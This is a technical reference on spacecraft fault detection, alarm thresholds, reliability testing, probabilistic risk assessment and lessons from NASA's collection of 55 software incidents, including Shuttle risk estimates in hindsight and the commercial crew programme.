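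When the sensors agree, a test firing can help distinguish a wrong model from a damaged thruster. The software commands a small movement and compares the actual effect with the predicted one. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) uses the ratio of actual to predicted effect to distinguish actuator faults from sensor faults. In its numerical example, a vehicle commanded to move 0.1 units moves 0.15, and the ratio of 1.5 indicates an actuator fault. Another vehicle's sensor has lost 30% of its sensitivity, which gives a ratio of 0.7. But by the paper's formulas, an actuator that delivers 70% of the commanded movement also gives 0.7, so a ratio below one could come from either fault and only a ratio above one points to the actuator.

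*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) shows why watching normal operation may not be enough to identify a fault. In its simplest example, a fault halves the effect of commands along one axis. If the controller never commands movement along that axis, the healthy and faulty models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

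Kong and colleagues simulated a satellite at Mars with reduced torque about one of its axes, running 500 trials for each test condition. With ordinary pointing commands, their software failed to identify the fault correctly in more than 45% of trials, even with a long series of measurements. Failures fell quickly when the software chose commands to make the possible faults look different. The improvement was smaller when the researchers halved the control force available for these tests.

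Software can also misdiagnose a fault that is not on its list. In a simulation of two water tanks, Kong and colleagues gave the system an unlisted fault in about 20% of trials. A standard version of the method always eventually chose a listed fault, so its failure rate approached 20%. The full method could reject every listed explanation, and its failure rate fell almost to zero as data accumulated. This result depends on the assumption that the unlisted fault behaves differently enough from the listed ones.

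Test firings near a space station are themselves dangerous. *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* describes software that chooses diagnostic movements while keeping the estimated risk within a limit. In a test on a robotic spacecraft simulator headed for a model comet, the software identified the faults and avoided a collision.

### How common faults appear in the data

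| Problem | Typical appearance | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Small residuals while the ship is still, then residuals with the same sign while it moves | Readings that repeat exactly |
| Biased sensor | A jump in the residual, which fades as the estimate follows the sensor | A different type of sensor |
| Intermittent sensor | Isolated large residuals or gaps | A count of bad readings over a longer period |
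| Shared sensor fault | Sensors agree with one another but are all wrong or silent | A sensor with different weaknesses |
| Wrong physical model | Residuals with the same sign, often after thruster firings | Test firings and independent sensors |
| Stale data | An error that grows with the ship's speed | Accurate time stamps |
| Low telemetry rate | Repeated values followed by jumps, with short events missing | The full-rate data on board |

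In the docking example, the limit of three standard deviations misses several of these problems. If the sensor begins to read 2 metres too long, the residual starts at one standard deviation and then shrinks as the estimate follows the sensor. After ten cycles, the estimate is 1.9 metres too long but the residual is only about 11 centimetres, so the fault is harder to detect than it was at the start.

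A frozen sensor is more dangerous in this example. The ship moves 1.4 metres closer in each cycle, but every frozen reading pulls the estimate back. The residual levels off at 5.6 metres, just below the 6-metre limit, so the filter never rejects a reading. The estimated range stops falling while the ship keeps approaching the station. A check for identical readings would catch the fault, since a working sensor with this much noise would almost never repeat a reading exactly.

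*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) reports how often a diagnostic system correctly identified each type of sensor fault. It concerns trucks, but spacecraft sensors can fail in the same ways. When the system offered a diagnosis, it was correct for 96.4% of constant offsets and 96.0% of intermittent zeros, but for only 63.1% of scaling errors and 65.2% of readings capped at a maximum. Scaling errors may be harder to recognise because their size varies. For example, a range sensor that reads 2% too long is off by 2 metres at 100 metres and 20 centimetres at 10 metres. Across all the faulty test cases, including those it left undiagnosed, the system offered a correct diagnosis about 71% of the time.

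One problem can affect several sensors at once even when no hardware is broken. After launch on Artemis I, both of Orion's star trackers stopped supplying measurements, and the attitude residuals had grown to nearly 0.3 degrees by the time measurements resumed. Sullivan and D'Souza attribute the gap to debris from the separation of the rocket's upper stage, which hid the star patterns. Later in the flight, thruster plumes also briefly made the trackers lose the stars. Switching trackers would not have helped, because both were healthy and faced the same obstruction.

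Stale data can make an accurate sensor look faulty. If a spacecraft is approaching its target at 14 centimetres a second, a range reading that arrives ten seconds late is 1.4 metres too long. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that conventional filters cannot directly use measurements from a different time than their current estimate. Orion stores its recent estimates so that it can match a measurement delayed by up to 3 seconds to the moment it was taken. This method depends on correct time stamps.

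A low telemetry rate causes a similar problem on the ground. If a channel reports every 30 seconds, a two-second fault has about a one in 15 chance of coinciding with a report. Software often fills the gaps by repeating the last value, which makes a healthy sensor look frozen and can make a frozen sensor harder to detect.

### Thresholds, persistence and delay

Lowering a threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. If software made one independent check in each of the 18,000 cycles of the ATV's last half hour, with a threshold of three standard deviations, noise alone would trigger about 49 alarms.

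More sensors make it harder to limit false alarms without missing real faults. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 channels, each checked once a second. To keep false alarms to one every ten days, the alarm limit would have to be about 6.8 standard deviations. According to the paper, a limit that high can hide slowly developing faults.

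Engineers can instead keep a lower limit and use a persistence counter, which raises the alarm only after several readings in a row exceed the limit. The table compares three rules for a fault that shifts the residual by four standard deviations, assuming that the shift lasts and that noise is independent between readings.

| Rule | False alarms in 18,000 checks | Chance of an alarm at the earliest opportunity | Earliest opportunity |
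|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | About 49 | 84% | First reading |
| One reading beyond 6.8 standard deviations | Fewer than one in a million | 0.3% | First reading |
| Three readings in a row beyond 3 standard deviations | About 0.0004 | 60% | Third reading |

The counter almost eliminates false alarms but delays detection by two readings. That delay is 0.2 seconds if readings come every 100 milliseconds and 20 seconds if they come every ten seconds. The counter prevents fewer false alarms when errors last longer than one reading, as they do when a thruster plume blocks a camera. A counter that resets after each good reading also misses a sensor that fails on every other reading.

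A cumulative-sum test is better at finding small, lasting shifts. It subtracts an allowance from each normalised residual, adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.5, a steady shift of 1.5 standard deviations adds about one to the total with each reading and reaches a limit of 5 after about five readings. But the test would miss the 2-metre bias in the docking example, because the filter's corrections shrink the residual before the total can build up. To detect that bias, the test needs a prediction that the faulty sensor has not corrupted.

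*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) applied cumulative sums to the output of a learned model of a space launcher's engine. The detector missed about 30% of faulty runs. It raised false alarms on 3% of healthy runs in one test set and 6% in another. Raising the limits to reduce false alarms caused more misses.

Developers can also make mistakes in the detector. Riecks, Storm and Hollingsworth (2011), in *Concept Development for Software Health Management*, classified problem reports from several programmes developing flight-critical software. Their 114 types of error include wrong thresholds, wrong sampling times, badly timed validity checks and incorrect responses to correctly detected faults.

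### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose that one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The detector catches 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 involve a real fault, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 are healthy, and the detector raises a false alarm on 999 of them.

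The detector therefore raises 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

P(fault, given an alarm) = 99 / 1,098 ≈ 9%

*Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) defines the "false alarm rate" as the share of healthy cases that trigger an alarm, which is 1% in this example. This can be confused with the share of alarms that are false, which is 91%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real (9% here), and recall is the share of real faults that the detector catches (99%).

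If a second detector with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the probability of a real fault rises from 9% to 91%. The second alarm may add no information if both detectors use the same faulty sensor.

### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can measure a detector's precision and recall on real telemetry with a public benchmark of ESA satellite data. According to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), the benchmark's two missions cover about 17.5 years and contain 844 expert-labelled events, of which only 148 are anomalies. Most of the others are rare but normal, such as an unusual operation that a detector could mistake for a fault.

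*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no labelled examples. Each month it learns normal behaviour from the previous month's data and adjusts its alarm threshold. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on the same two missions, three of which learned from labelled anomalies. The table includes the paper's graph attention network, which learns how channels affect one another, and its elliptic envelope, which flags data far from the statistical centre.

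| Detector | Telemetry | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1 | 85% | 41% |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 2 | 72% | 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | Mission 1, all channels | 83% | 63% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | Mission 1, six channels | 84% | 1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, elliptic envelope | Mission 1, all channels | 0.7% | 46% |
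| Nguyen and colleagues, elliptic envelope | Mission 2, eleven channels | 100% | 7% |

Even in the best of these results, more than a third of the anomalies went undetected. Performance also depends heavily on the data. The graph attention network found 63% of anomalies when it used all the channels and almost none when it used six. The elliptic envelope raised about 145 alarms for each real one on Mission 1. On part of Mission 2, it raised no false alarms but missed 93% of the anomalies.

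These scores also suit mission control better than a crew with minutes to act. Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart into one event, so a long series of alarms may count only once. They also use the experts' labels to keep short events from disappearing when they convert the telemetry to regular intervals, but those labels would not exist during a live mission.

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026), Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with simultaneous faults in its sensors and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft. They assumed its gyroscopes worked perfectly. In 100 trials covering ten combinations of faults, their learned method identified the right combination 67% of the time, compared with 70% for an extended Kalman filter.

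Ibrahim and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 3.67% for their method and 31% for the Kalman filter, but the two rates seem to measure different things. Their method gave 33 wrong answers, each falsely naming one combination. Dividing 33 by the 900 opportunities to do so gives 3.67%. The same calculation would give 3.3% for the Kalman filter, which had 30 wrong answers. Every trial included a fault, so neither rate measures how often a healthy spacecraft would trigger an alarm.

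*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) reports that an AI assistant for monitoring spacecraft power systems located faults with 89.43% accuracy. The assistant took an average of 49 seconds to analyse the data and locate a fault. That may be fast enough for a slowly draining battery, but a ship docking at 14 centimetres a second would move almost 7 metres in that time.

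### When to act on an alarm

Whether to obey an alarm depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as the probability of a fault. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the extra cost of ignoring a real fault compared with responding to it. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, while ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is better when

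p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an alarm during docking has a 9% chance of being real. Ignoring a real fault leads to a collision, which is 1,000 times as bad as the time and propellant lost by backing away needlessly. The crew should then back away whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. They would be right to respond to this alarm even though it is false about ten times out of eleven.

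The threshold rises if the response is itself dangerous. If a needless launch abort rates 200 on the same scale, the threshold becomes 200 / 1,200, or about 17%, and a 9% chance of a fault no longer justifies an abort. Further checks may be the best choice if there is time. Repeated false alarms can also raise F, because each retreat uses propellant that the crew may need later, and people may begin to ignore the alarms.

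Good diagnosis does not guarantee a good decision. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), language models diagnosed a shifted centre of gravity in a simulated underwater vehicle and decided whether to continue its mission. GPT-5.5 listed the true cause among its top three in 85% to 90% of trials. A smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, did so in 30% to 42%, and it aborted the mission in every trial where the fault was manageable. Always aborting makes sense only if a needless abort does very little harm compared with ignoring a serious fault.

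The rule also needs a trustworthy value of p, which depends on the detector's false alarm rate, and that rate may change in use. Alcarria and colleagues set their threshold to flag the most extreme 1% of scores, but caution that this does not guarantee a 1% false alarm rate. On Mission 2, their system marked about 20% of normal samples as anomalous. If the detector in the earlier example had a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 1%, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 9% to 0.5%. That drop would reverse any decision with a threshold between 0.5% and 9%, but would not affect the docking decision, which has a threshold of 0.1%.

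Uncertainty about how often faults occur can also affect whether a crew should respond to an alarm. With 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1% if one check in 10,000 involves a fault, and 50% if one in 100 does. Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false response, so that responding is the better choice when the chance of a real fault is above 5%. A crew that assumes the lower fault rate will ignore the alarm. If the higher rate is correct, the expected harm from ignoring it is 19 times the expected harm from responding. A new spacecraft may have flown too few times to show which rate is closer to the truth.

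## What testing and risk estimates can show before flight

Before a spacecraft first flies, its builders have to judge its safety from tests and calculations. A single test can expose an unsuspected fault, but showing that fatal failures are rare can take thousands of successful trials, and a crewed vehicle may fly only once or twice before people board it.

### What each kind of test exercises

The simplest tests check software against its written requirements. If a requirement says a valve must close within two seconds of a leak alarm, testers simulate the alarm and time the valve. This test won't show whether two seconds is too slow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, distinguishes verification from validation in its *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006). Verification shows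 that a safety measure works and that engineers built it properly, while validation shows that it was the right measure to build.

Engineers also connect real flight hardware to simulated sensors and engines, which can reveal timing errors. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a 1984 case in which two parts of the Shuttle's program could run in the same cycle and upset the timing between the "arm" and "fire" commands to the box that released the boosters and fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. Engineers believed that the box would cope, and a simulation built on that belief would have missed the problem. A test of the real hardware, within hours of a planned launch, showed that the box would not cope.

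In fault injection, testers deliberately break something and watch how the rest of the system responds. Shuttle crew training did this in September 1981, when the astronauts of the second mission practised an emergency landing in Spain after a simulated failure of all three main engines. All four primary computers froze, and the crew switched to the backup software. The software flown on the first mission had contained the same error, which appeared only if the computers detected the third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second.

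That window is about half a second wide. If testers had varied the interval between the two failures evenly across a 100-second range, about one run in 200 would have fallen inside the window, and they would have needed nearly 600 runs for a 95% chance of finding the error. Laboratory time was also scarce. One of Orr's tests ran for 18 hours, which took six or seven weeks because he had only three hours on the computers each weekend.

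In formal proof, engineers describe a program and its required behaviour mathematically, then prove that the program behaves as required for every permitted input, not just a sample. Those inputs include every possible interval between engine failures. The requirement itself may still be mistaken, and the proof holds only if the computer and sensors behave as the engineers assumed.

An uncrewed flight tests the whole vehicle in its real environment. This matters because some accidents come from interactions between parts that work well separately, as when foam from the Shuttle's fuel tank pierced Columbia's wing. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that subsystem tests tend not to reveal such interactions. Flights of the complete vehicle might reveal them, but they cost too much to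 repeat often. Each flight also tests only one set of conditions, so a flight on which every engine works provides no information about an error like the one that froze the computers in 1981.

### How many successes are needed

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials, then

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 successes has a probability of about 5%, and when p is higher, such a run is even less likely. After 3,000 successes, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. The number of successes they need for any other limit is

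n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A single failure among the trials raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700.

Under NASA's commercial crew programme, the contracts for SpaceX's Dragon and Boeing's Starliner set a loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the space station, as SpaceNews reported. Demonstrating by flight that a spacecraft meets this limit would take about 800 missions without a death or permanently disabling injury, whereas the Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years. Two successful test flights support only the claim that the chance of failure is below 78%.

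The trials must also resemble real use. Three thousand simulated dockings with perfect sensors reveal almost nothing about docking with a faulty one.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Some safety-critical systems have targets as strict as one failure in a billion missions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can confirm such a rate. If each mission lasts ten hours, a system that just meets the target will run an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

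Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, also examine ways to shorten the tests. One is to fix errors as they are found and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 errors and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. A program that handles one input a day might need only 16 months of testing, but flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

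Voting among separately written programs has the same problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in several billion hours. But if shared mistakes made them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

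Crewed spaceflight has looser reliability targets, so testing against them is more feasible. Late in the Shuttle programme, NASA put the chance of a fatal software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 13,000 simulated ascents, or about 77 days of running time at eight and a half minutes each. The harder task is to choose 13,000 ascents in which faults, winds and crew actions occur as often as they do in reality, and to recognise every wrong output.

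To support stronger claims, researchers add other kinds of evidence to testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* accepts that science can justify only fairly modest reliability claims. Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try.

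Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex main system with a backup so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may contain no errors at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, give the resulting limit:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

The chance that a main system and its backup both fail is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it can fail at all. This limit pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, so nobody has to show that the two fail independently. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both will fail at most once in 100,000 uses. Confirming the combined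 rate directly would take 300,000 trials without a failure, but confirming the main system's rate takes only 3,000. The 1% is the weak point, because it is a judgement based on proof and analysis and would be undermined by a requirement that is wrong for both systems.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* uses the record of earlier, similar systems to help estimate how likely a program is to be free of errors. Suppose the record justifies 90% confidence that a program has no errors, and that a flawed version would fail on average once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without failure, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 10% to about 4%. If engineers had started with only 50% confidence, the same result would leave about a 27% chance of a flaw.

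### Calculating risk from its parts

Since NASA cannot fly 800 missions first, it calculates the risk to a crew from the risks of smaller events. This is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts often use a fault tree, which starts with an accident and works back to its possible causes. Here is a small one for a launch, with invented figures except for the 1 in 200, which is NASA's limit for failures of the abort system:

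- The crew die during launch if both of these happen:
  - The rocket fails, through either
    - a hardware failure (1 in 100), or
    - a guidance software error (1 in 1,000).
  - The abort does not save them, because either
    - the abort system does not work (1 in 200), or
    - it works but the crew do not survive (1 in 20).

For rare events, analysts can add the probabilities of alternative causes, and they multiply the probabilities of independent events that must both happen:

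P(crew die) ≈ (0.01 + 0.001) × (0.005 + 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,700. But suppose the same software also controls the abort, so that one error disables both. The abort then offers no protection against the software's 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and the total risk rises to about 1 in 650. Analysts can include this connection in their estimate only if they know about it.

The result of a risk estimate also depends on what it includes. In 2018, four NASA offices planned to assess the commercial crew vehicles in four ways, according to *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. "Operational measures" in the table include using the station's cameras to inspect a docked capsule for damage.

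| Office | Loss-of-crew limit | Space debris model | Operational measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | Excluded |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | Excluded |
| Programme's safety chief | 1 in 200 | New | Excluded |
| Agency certification | 1 in 150 | New | Included |

Debris had the largest effect on the estimates. NASA's requirements for these vehicles allow a risk of 1 in 200 for the whole mission but only 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, which leaves up to 60% of the allowance for the time in orbit. Both companies improved their estimates by adding debris shielding, so a better estimate does not necessarily mean safer automation. According to GAO, NASA recorded that Boeing had met its contract limit in August 2019. Four months later, Starliner's first test flight exposed software errors that ground tests had missed.

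NASA's programme manager told GAO that estimates of the probability of losing the crew work best as a design tool. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, similarly describes using risk assessment to find the largest contributors to risk so that managers can reduce them.

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

The Shuttle program shows how wrong a risk estimate can be. When the fleet began flying, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a press report on collectSPACE. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. Benjamin and colleagues compared the results with several predictions.

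| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, early in the programme | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Hindsight, first flight (1981) | 1 in 12 |
| Hindsight, near the end (2011) | 1 in 90 |

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents revealed those causes. The total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam, because more debris hit the Shuttle.

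The hindsight figures also come from a model, and nobody can check them directly. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was about 8%, which is unlikely but quite possible. By the earlier formula, those 24 successes supported only a claim that the risk was below about 12%, so they did not justify the managers' confidence.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment just before the Challenger accident would have found only a fifth of the true risk. For a new system with new technology and heavy schedule pressure, they suggest assuming that the hidden risks are about four times as large as the known ones. A calculated risk of 1 in 270 would then become 1 in 54. For a system with familiar technology and little time pressure, they suggest assuming that the hidden and known risks are about equal, which would give 1 in 135. These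 ratios are rough because they are based on only a handful of programmes.

### How the estimates count software and people

Software does not wear out, and its faults are mostly systematic, not random, according to the FAA's guide. A faulty line of code will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the fault arise. The probability of that failure in a fault tree is therefore the chance that a flight will meet those conditions. Analysts cannot estimate that chance for an error they have not found.

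NASA's Shuttle risk assessment left out errors in the primary flight software until an analysis that Orr contributed to led NASA to add them. In hindsight, the estimated chance of a fatal software error was 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the program, about 2% of the total risk both times. At the time of the Challenger accident, the software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years. Only about one in 50 of the errors in the ascent and entry software could have killed a crew. Developers of a new spacecraft don't have this kind of error history to draw on.

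Analysts can count human intervention as another branch of the tree. Suppose a software error on one flight in 1,000 will kill the crew unless they switch to a backup, and they fail to switch one time in 50. The risk of losing the crew is then 1 in 50,000 per flight. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method in which a constant shortage of time makes human error five times as likely, which would raise that risk to 1 in 10,000.

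People can also do something harmful that nobody expected, such as shutting down a healthy engine. Risk assessments usually include failures to take a required action but leave out these unexpected actions. An estimate may therefore include the chance that the crew rescues the vehicle but not the chance that they endanger it by doing something unexpected.

### The case for an abort system

Ryan (2023), in *The Difficulties with Replacing Crew Launch Abort Systems with Designed Reliability*, disputes some designers' argument that a reusable rocket could become as reliable as an airliner and would then need no escape system. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while three of 147 crewed Soyuz launches ended in aborts. Ryan also counts two ascent-related disasters in 135 Shuttle launches. Columbia, one of the two, is a weaker example because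 its crew reached orbit before anyone understood how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Ryan works for Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, a capsule with an abort system.

An abort system reduces the number of tests needed to support a low estimate of crew risk. Suppose a rocket fails once in 100 launches and its abort system saves the crew 95% of the time. The risk to the crew is then 1 in 2,000 per launch. About 300 launches without a failure would support the rocket's failure rate with 95% confidence, and 59 successful abort trials would do the same for the abort system's success rate. Without an abort system, the rocket would need about 6,000 launches without a failure to support the same crew risk.

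An abort system also protects the crew if the estimate is wrong. If the builders calculate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but the true rate is 1 in 50, a crew without an abort system faces a 1 in 50 risk of death. A system that saves the crew in 95% of failures reduces that risk to 1 in 1,000. This works only if the abort system can survive whatever destroys the rocket and has enough warning to act. It can also harm a crew by firing when nothing is wrong.

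NASA requires that the crew of a commercial vehicle be able to abort at any point from the launch pad to orbit. If the rocket loses thrust or attitude control during ascent, the abort must have a 95% chance of success, and the builders must show this with at least 90% confidence. Showing it with real aborts alone would take 45 successes in a row, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. The Shuttle's crew could not abort safely at every point in the ascent. Some combinations of engine failures left them with no way to survive, and a booster failure was almost certain to kill them.

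### Autonomous equipment on the Moon

Machines that build landing pads or move soil on the Moon will work without constant human control, and eventually near astronauts. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) proposes giving them independence in phases, and requiring them to meet measures of success before each step. They would probably start in isolation, where a failure would damage only the machine, and later work around other vehicles, habitats and people.

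The proposal draws on the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which separately rate a system's technical maturity and how far people can reasonably trust it, each from 1 to 9. People may give dangerous work too early to a system with low maturity and high trust, or leave a mature system idle because trust in it is low. Neither rating is a probability of failure, so even a system with high scores needs trials to estimate that probability.

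Phased use is an inexpensive way to collect those trials. If a machine makes 300 trips hauling soil without a failure, its operators can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one trip in 100. But the claim covers only the conditions of those trips. Once astronauts walk through the work area, the machine has to detect and avoid them, and its 300 trips across empty ground don't show that it can.

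## What 55 software incidents show

Tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Past incidents include many that nobody anticipated. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, has collected 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books and other documents. Prokop included an incident if automation acted unexpectedly or failed to act, and if different software might have changed the outcome. The incident also had to result in death, injury, a serious close call, or the loss of a mission, time or money.

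Of the 55 incidents, 31 involved spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles, 8 aircraft and 2 missiles. The other 6 involved medical devices and commercial networks, such as a power grid.

The dataset includes incidents in which software was not the root cause. In 2015 a rocket failed while carrying an uncrewed Dragon capsule to the space station. Opening the parachutes might have saved the capsule, but its software did not allow that during launch, so the accident was included.

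For each incident, the teams recorded whether the software produced wrong output or none, whether restarting it would have cleared the problem, where the error originated, and whether extra code could have prevented it. They also judged whether the project could reasonably have foreseen the problem and whether it was an ordinary programming mistake.

### Main results

The figures below are this reference's own count from Prokop's published table. The last column covers the ten incidents on crewed spacecraft.

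| Finding | All 55 incidents | Share | Ten crewed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 | 85% | 9 |
| No output, or severe lag | 8 | 15% | 1 |
| Restart judged useful | 4 | 7% | 1 |
| Origin: code or logic | 32 | 58% | 5 |
| Origin: stored data | 9 | 16% | 3 |
| Origin: sensor input | 8 | 15% | 1 |
| Origin: command | 6 | 11% | 1 |
| Missing code | 22 | 40% | 3 |
| Not reasonably foreseeable | 9 | 16% | 1 |
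| Programming mistake | 10 | 18% | 0 |

The recount matches Prokop's percentages except for programming mistakes, which the paper's abstract puts at 16% and the body at 18%. Programming mistakes caused 10 of the 55 incidents, or 18%, so the abstract is wrong.

The software produced wrong output almost six times as often as it went silent. Half of the silent failures were on the ground, in a power grid, Amazon's servers, Facebook and the US flight-notice system. Without the medical devices, commercial networks and flight-notice system, the gap is even wider, and wrong output accounts for 44 of the remaining 48 incidents, or 92%.

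A restart would have corrected only one of the 47 cases of wrong output. In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a growing rounding error had put its clock out by 0.34 seconds. The incoming missile travelled about 570 metres in that time. The battery failed to intercept it, and 28 soldiers died. A restart would have reset the clock. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that engineers had already identified a software fix, but wartime conditions delayed its installation.

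In most other cases, a restart would have loaded the same faulty program or data. The Mars rover Spirit restarted repeatedly in 2004 because its memory was full. Repeated restarts shut down the engine of Israel's Beresheet lander during its final descent to the Moon in 2019.

None of the incidents came from the choice of programming language, compiler or operating system. Prokop therefore recommends that a backup program have its own requirements and tests, and considers a different software platform less important. Two teams working from the same incomplete requirements may leave out the same code, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same unusual inputs. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) also recommends testing with real sensors and, where possible, over the full length of a mission, and a 100-hour test might have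 exposed the Patriot error.

Prokop expects errors in stored data to become more important, because developers increasingly adapt software to each flight by changing its data instead of its code. The dataset does not yet show this. Such errors caused 4 of the 23 incidents before 2000 (17%) and 5 of the 32 since then (16%).

### Incidents on crewed spacecraft

Six of the ten crewed incidents occurred on Gemini 3 and 5, Apollo 8 and 10, and Soyuz TM-5 and TMA-1. The other four are the Shuttle's first launch attempt, one error that affected Shuttle missions STS-108 to STS-110, the STS-124 fuelling failure, and the space station's loss of attitude control in 2021. The ten exclude uncrewed Dragon and Starliner flights, including the 2019 test when a clock error kept Starliner from reaching the station.

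Nine of the ten incidents involved wrong output. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the true share could be from about 60% to 98%. The split between origins is even less certain. Prokop treats the wrongly set switch on Apollo 10 as bad data, but it could equally count as a wrong command. Reclassifying that one incident would give data and commands two incidents each.

None of the ten incidents killed anyone. All seven fatal incidents in the dataset involved aircraft, medical devices or the Patriot missile. This is weak evidence that software poses little danger to crews, because spacecraft fleets make so few flights. Even if the risk of a fatal software error had stayed at the 1 in 600 estimated for the first Shuttle flight, the chance of completing all 135 flights without one would have been about 80%.

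### Eight problems with sensor input

| Year | Vehicle | Input to the software | Result | Missing code? | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Aries rocket | Erroneous command from a failing computer | Rocket lost | No | Yes |
| 1992 | F-22 fighter | Pilot's control movements, with a lag in the response | Crash | Yes | No |
| 1999 | Mars Polar Lander | Jolt in the landing switches | Lander lost | Yes | Yes |
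| 2008 | Shuttle, STS-124 | Four different signals from one sensor input | Fuelling stopped | Yes | Yes |
| 2008 | Qantas 72 | Brief false values from one of three units | 119 people injured | Yes | No |
| 2008 | B-2 bomber | Wrong readings from damp pressure sensors | Crash; crew ejected | Yes | No |
| 2018–19 | Boeing 737 MAX | False reading from a single sensor | 346 deaths in two crashes | Yes | No |
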